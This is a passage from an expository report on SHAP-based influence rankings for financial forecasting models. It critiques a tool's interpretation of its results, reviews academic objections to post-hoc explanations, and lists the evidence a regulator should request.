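SHAP's missingness property gives a SHAP value of zero to a missing input, but not necessarily to an input whose value is zero. For example, suppose a model multiplies a market's return by 0.5, and the return averages 2% in the background data. If today's return is zero, its SHAP value is −1 percentage point.

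The interpretation of consistency is also wrong, because the property is about two models, not two shocks. If 80% of a portfolio is in a market that falls 30%, and 20% is in one that falls 45%, the smaller shock causes a loss of 24% of the portfolio and the larger one only 9%. Similarly, in SHARC's war scenario, Hong Kong's index falls 45% and the eurozone's 40%, but the eurozone index contributes most to the capital figure. Vadrevu nevertheless reports that the contributions match the shocks, and recommends reviewing any scenario in which they don't.

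The baseline is also a problem. In the same scenario, the British and Japanese indices fall by 30%, and Vadrevu describes them as "mitigating" the loss. This is odd, because Vadrevu gives the baseline as capital before the stress, and against that baseline a 30% fall should increase the loss on an ordinary portfolio. It could look like a benefit if the background data already included a larger fall. For example, suppose a portfolio is split equally between two markets that fall 40% and 30%. They contribute −20 and −15 points against a reference of no change, but −2.5 and +2.5 points against a reference in which both fall 35%. A bank's board could easily conclude from the second pair of figures that the market with the 30% fall had reduced its losses.

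Vadrevu also recommends cutting positions instead of hedging volatility when average returns account for more than 80% of the capital figure. A 40% fall over 252 trading days is only about 0.2% a day, while the capital figure in the war scenario is 2.2%. In the usual formula, which adds the average return to a multiple of volatility, the average return would account for only about a tenth of the figure. It could still account for most of the change from the baseline, but that would be a poor reason to ignore volatility.

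An auditor can use SHARC to see how the 14 predictions affect capital through the formula that uses them, but not how the machine-learning model makes those predictions.

### The case against post-hoc explanations

#### Rudin: use an interpretable model instead

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can understand directly. One of her premises is that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it. That premise is a strong objection to methods that explain a model by building a simpler imitation.

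This objection is weaker against exact marginal SHAP, which averages the forecasting model's own outputs. Another analyst with the same model and background data can reproduce each value. The values become misleading when readers mistake them for the model's full rule or use them to answer a question that the value function does not cover.

Rudin's other main premise is that interpretable models often perform about as well as black boxes. Supervisors can test this by asking a firm to compare the two. In Jiao's study of share returns, boosted trees were the only method that beat a constant forecast of zero for more stocks than the linear method did, and the neural network came last. On that evidence, a firm might justify using boosted trees but not the neural network. Rudin is right that the firm should have to show what the extra complexity achieves.

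#### Bordt and co-authors: the two sides may have opposing interests

Sebastian Bordt and co-authors argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations don't work when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Their reason is that a complex model has no single correct explanation, so whoever produces one can influence what it shows, even unintentionally.

Instead of relying on the firm's ranking, a supervisor can specify the players, background data and algorithm in advance, then rerun the analysis itself. This requires access to the model and enough skilled staff. Without them, the supervisor should treat the ranking as the firm's description of its own model.

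An authority that uses its own forecasting model internally has less of a conflict of interest. But if it cites the ranking to justify closer scrutiny of a bank or country, the conflict-of-interest objection applies again, and that bank or country should also be able to check the calculation.

#### Bilodeau and co-authors: the same values can hide opposite behaviour

Blair Bilodeau and co-authors proved impossibility theorems for SHAP and other methods whose credits add up to the output and combine additively across models. For sufficiently flexible models, these methods can be no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

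A simple example shows how this can happen. Take two forecasters with one input each:

f₁ = a

f₂ = 4a − 3a²

If the reading is 1 and the reference is zero, both forecasts are 1 and both SHAP values are 1. If the reading rises to 1.1, the first forecast rises to 1.1 but the second falls to 0.77. The SHAP values correctly divide the difference from the reference, but they can't show which way the forecast will move if the reading changes.

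The direct way to find out how the model will respond to a changed input is to change the input and run the model again. SHAP can still account for a forecast, but the theorems rule out treating it as a general guide to the model's response.

#### Günther and co-authors: one explanation may reveal almost nothing about a complex model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of one case adds to what someone already knows about a model. They start with all the models a developer might have built, such as all possible decision trees, and keep those that give the known output for the case. From these, they keep only the models that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a less complex set, which roughly means that its models are less able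 to fit random noise.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general. Intuitively, a large enough tree can reproduce the SHAP values for one case and still give almost any predictions for other cases. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow. They also show that some other kinds of explanation become informative if they come with a guarantee that they hold for similar cases. They doubt that current explanations of single cases could satisfy the AI Act's right to an explanation.

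One reply is that these results set a demanding standard. A regulator may only want to know why this month's forecast is above average, and SHAP can explain that without revealing much about the rest of the model. A firm can also disclose the missing facts, such as the depth of its trees or limits on how quickly the output can change. But these disclosures need checking, because a model that adds up 500 shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree, and the result for a single shallow tree may then not apply.

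### Do these results apply to averaged rankings?

The proofs by Günther and colleagues concern an explanation of one case, so they don't directly apply to a ranking that averages many explanations. Explaining 250 forecasts for 47 countries produces 11,750 SHAP values, which rule out many more possible models than the 47 values from one forecast, but the published ranking reduces them to 47 scores or fewer and so discards most of that information.

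Averaging absolute values also removes direction. The forecasters 0.5a + 0.2b and 0.5a − 0.2b have the same mean absolute SHAP values under the marginal version, even though a higher reading from country B raises the first forecast and lowers the second. An averaged ranking is therefore less useful for questions about direction than the separate explanations it averages.

Despite all these objections, if a country's exact marginal SHAP score is above zero, the model's output must depend on that country's data for at least some combinations of inputs, realistic or not. This is because exact marginal SHAP gives zero to any country whose data the model doesn't use, however complex the model is.

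### Alternatives to a ranking

A regulator can often get better evidence without SHAP, depending on the question.

| Approach | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The complete forecasting rule | It may forecast less accurately, and a long rule is still hard to understand |
| Direct testing | How forecasts respond to specific changes in the data | It covers only the changes that someone tries |
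| Outcome monitoring | Whether the forecasts are accurate | It can take years and doesn't explain errors |
| Influence ranking | Which entities' data moved the forecasts most | It doesn't establish direction, accuracy or cause |

An interpretable model can still be hard to read. A linear model with 188 inputs has 188 coefficients, and when the inputs are correlated, refitting the model can change those coefficients greatly. Interpretability helps most when the model is small, with a few well-chosen inputs or groups of inputs.

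Direct testing is usually the best way to investigate a particular entity. The regulator can lower country B's reading by one point, delay it by a month or replace it with last year's figure, and record the new forecast. It should also run a test in which closely related countries change with B, because a change in B alone may be unrealistic. A ranking can help by showing which entities to test first.

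Computing the ranking requires access to a working copy of the model, which firms that buy models from outside suppliers may struggle to provide. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on third-party models.

Outcome monitoring is the only approach in the table that directly tests accuracy, but it is slow for monthly forecasts. If a model's typical error rises by 25%, a standard test at the 5% level needs about two years of monthly outcomes for an even chance of detecting the change, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. The Bank of England warns that checking every six months may be too infrequent for models that update themselves. It recommends that firms define clear triggers for a new review and consider keeping a fallback model ready.

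A supervisor usually does best to check the model's accuracy first, then compare it with a simpler model, and then use the ranking to plan direct tests. An authority should do the same before acting on its own forecasting model. If the simpler model is nearly as accurate, it is probably the better basis for a decision the authority must defend.

### What the regulator should receive

A ranking is useful as evidence only if the regulator receives enough information to check it. The list below combines the record-keeping requirements in OSFI's guideline with the tests that an influence ranking needs.

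| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, the decision that depends on it, and the claims that the ranking does not support |
| Model | Version, owner, training dates, data sources, approved uses and known limitations |
| Accuracy | Forecast errors on later dates, alongside those of a simple model |
| Ranking rule | Target, horizon, players, treatment of own lags, and order of adding and averaging |
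| SHAP method | Marginal or conditional version, algorithm, software version, and number of sampled orders or coalitions |
| Background data | Dates, entities, number of rows, selection method, data release and mean forecast |
| Scores | Every entity's score and units, and the direction in which a higher reading usually moves the forecast |
| Stability | Separate rank ranges for sampling error, new backgrounds, refitted models and rival models |
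| Known-answer test | How often the method finds a planted influence, and which entities rank high when there is none |
| Direct tests | Changes in the forecast when data from the leading entities change or go missing |
| Analyst's choices | The choices made before seeing any results, and all the other rankings that the analyst computed |
| Reproduction | Data, code, random seeds and sampled orders, or secure access to them |
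| Independent review | The reviewer's name, what they reran, and any unresolved disagreements |
| Monitoring | Events that trigger a new ranking, the fallback model, and conditions for stopping use |

The amount of detail should depend on the decision. The scores, a basic stability test and a few direct tests may be enough if an authority only wants to know which data feeds to check first. If a bank wants to use the forecasting model to set its capital, the supervisor should expect the complete file and rerun at least part of the analysis.

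An authority that uses a ranking to justify action against a firm or country should give that party as much of the file as confidentiality allows. The party needs at least its own score, the rank range, the background data and the direct tests. If it knows only its rank, it can't tell whether that rank reflects the model's use of its data, an unusual reference period or a near tie with the entities below it.
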